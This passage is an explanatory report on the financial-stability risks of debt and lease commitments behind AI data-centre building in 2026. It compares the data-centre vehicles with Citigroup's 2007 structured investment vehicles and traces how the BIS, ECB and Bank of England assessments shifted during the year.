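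Suppliers can have sound reasons to finance customers. Frost and colleagues explain that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, which an outside lender cannot. Investing can also help a company secure scarce inputs. But other lenders may treat the supplier's financing as a sign of confidence in the customer, even though the supplier also has sales to protect. Barr has warned that opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". If lenders cannot tell which companies depend on Firm C, they may also lend less to companies that do not.

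### The comparison with Citigroup in 2007

The ECB compares several features of AI finance to the subprime crisis. For obligations kept off the balance sheet, Lichtenberg uses the example of Citigroup, calling the ECB's adverse case "the Citi moment in slow motion". To avoid rating downgrades and forced sales, the bank announced in December 2007 that it would absorb $49 billion of assets that its structured investment vehicles had kept off its balance sheet.

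A structured investment vehicle made money by borrowing short-term at low rates and buying longer-term securities that paid more. It had to keep replacing its loans as they fell due. When lenders lost confidence in the summer of 2007, many refused to lend again, and the vehicles faced having to sell their securities when there were few buyers.

| | Citigroup's vehicles, 2007 | Data centre vehicles, 2026 |
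|---|---|---|
| Funding | Largely short- and medium-term debt, which the vehicles had to keep replacing | Mostly long-term bonds and private loans |
| Collateral | Bank debt, mortgage-backed bonds and other securities | Buildings, power equipment and sometimes chips |
| Disclosure | Investors knew of the vehicles but had little warning that Citigroup would take them back | Tenants disclose leases and maximum guarantees, but many vehicles publish no accounts |
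| Sponsor's earnings | Citigroup lost almost $10 billion in the last quarter of 2007 | Large operating profits at most hyperscalers, but negative free cash flow |

Funding is the biggest difference. A vehicle with $4 billion of debt due within three months can fail even if every security it owns is still paying interest, because its lenders can refuse to renew. A data centre vehicle with a 20-year bond doesn't need to renew its debt every few months, so it can pay its bondholders as long as the tenant pays the rent, even if investors lose confidence in AI.

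Among the similarities to 2008, the ECB's economists list loans that last longer than the assets they paid for. If a company borrows for ten years to buy chips that are useful for five, it has to repay half the debt after the chips have stopped earning much. Some AI borrowers may be in this position, which causes losses that build up over years. Citigroup's vehicles had the opposite problem, debts that were too short for their assets, which can cause a sudden run.

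Funds that lend to data centres could still face runs. A data centre loan may last fifteen years, but the fund's investors may want to withdraw their money next quarter, or its own bank loan may fall due next year. A developer with a short construction loan also has to replace it when the building opens, and might find that lenders are no longer willing to provide a new one.

It is harder to say whether data centres are better collateral than the securities in Citigroup's vehicles. A lender can inspect a data centre, and a building with a good electricity supply should be useful to someone. But many of Citigroup's securities were also sound, and their prices fell mainly because nobody wanted to buy them. Data centres could also lack buyers in an AI downturn, because few companies can use a one-gigawatt campus and those that can may all have too much space. Chips are weaker collateral than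 buildings because they lose value even in good years.

Companies that might have to pay now disclose their exposure better. Meta, for example, reports the most it could lose at Hyperion. But Citigroup had not guaranteed most of the vehicles' debt, and it took them back largely to protect their creditors and its own reputation, a decision that no list of its contracts would have included. A technology company could also do more than its contracts require, for example by rescuing a developer whose data centre it needs, and the $4 trillion doesn't include that possibility either.

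Citigroup's earnings collapsed when it most needed them. The vehicles' assets were only about 2 per cent of its $2.2 trillion balance sheet, and most of its losses came from mortgage investments elsewhere in the bank. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their money from advertising, software, shopping and ordinary cloud services, so they could lose a great deal on AI and still pay their rent. Oracle has a weaker credit rating and leases that are large relative to its business, and Anthropic has no older business that could cover losses on AI.

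A sudden collapse like the one that threatened Citigroup's vehicles therefore looks unlikely at the strongest hyperscalers. The comparison better fits smaller developers and AI companies, and funds that make long-term loans but may have to repay their own investors sooner.

### The case that the risks are contained

Slok (2026) argues in *AI and Financial Stability*, a June talk published on the ECB's website, that a correction would be slower and more orderly than in earlier technology booms. He contrasts the late 1990s, when companies relied on the stock market and short-term bank credit, with today's funding from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. An investor with obligations 20 years away has little need to sell a data centre loan in a panic. Slok also cites research that found insurers tend to steady bond prices in downturns.

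He also argues that many private data centre loans are safer than they look, because lenders have both a guarantee from a large technology company and a claim on land, buildings or chips. Lenders would lose nothing if the guarantor paid, and could sell the collateral if it could not. Such a loan might then do better in a downturn than an ordinary bond from the same company.

The comparison with Citigroup's vehicles shows that the argument about long-term investors is strong. The strength of the argument about double protection depends on what goes wrong. If a single developer fails through bad management, the guarantor should still be able to pay and the collateral should keep its value. If demand for AI computing falls everywhere, the guarantor earns less while the data centre loses value, so lenders have less protection than the two promises appear to provide. Slok himself expects a faster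 and more concentrated adjustment if AI falls short of expectations than if it exceeds them.

Slok's talk suggests that regulators should examine public markets at least as closely as private ones. He works for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm with a large private credit business, so he has an interest in how regulators view such loans. That interest does not make him wrong, and hyperscalers have, as he says, sold very large amounts of ordinary bonds.

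The hyperscalers' cash flow, which limited their borrowing until this year, is also reassuring, even though the Fed compares the present buildout with the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Negative free cash flow weakens this protection but does not remove it, because much of the spending is voluntary. A company that generates $100 billion in cash from its operations and spends $120 billion on equipment could stop borrowing by cutting that spending by $20 billion. The commitments in the $4 trillion reduce how much spending companies are free to cut.

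### How official assessments changed during 2026

In the January bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) predicted the move towards debt and judged that risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". They added that the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. They also thought share prices had risen much further than the pricing of the companies' debt seemed to justify.

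Their judgement came before most of this year's growth in commitments. By mid-2026, the five hyperscalers' unstarted leases had grown by about two-thirds, and Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments had more than quintupled.

By June the BIS sounded more worried. Its annual report identified circular financing and poorly disclosed pledges of assets as risks to the whole financial system, according to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026). A pledge gives one lender first claim on an asset, so other lenders who don't know about it may overestimate how much they would recover if the borrower defaults. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) reports that the BIS was also concerned about how much AI funding passes through loosely regulated private credit.

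In October, Frost and colleagues concluded that circular investments have economic reasons behind them, "yet they entail macroeconomic risks and increase opacity". Like the January bulletin, theirs gives only its authors' views, so the change in tone is not a formal change in the BIS's position.

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that its rapid growth is tying together more parts of the global financial system, which makes stress in one area more likely to reach another. The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

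The Bank of England also has a $4 trillion figure, which is easy to confuse with the ECB's. It includes debt the companies have already issued, as well as their leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). It also covers a different group of companies. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, but not Nvidia, Broadcom or Anthropic. The two totals are close partly by coincidence, and neither is a forecast of losses.

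Investors changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings several times between July and November. The Bank found that trouble in one market had spread little to others and that the UK financial system had been resilient. These months were a fairly mild test of the commitments because the leases in the central banks' totals had not started and most of the promised payments were not yet due.
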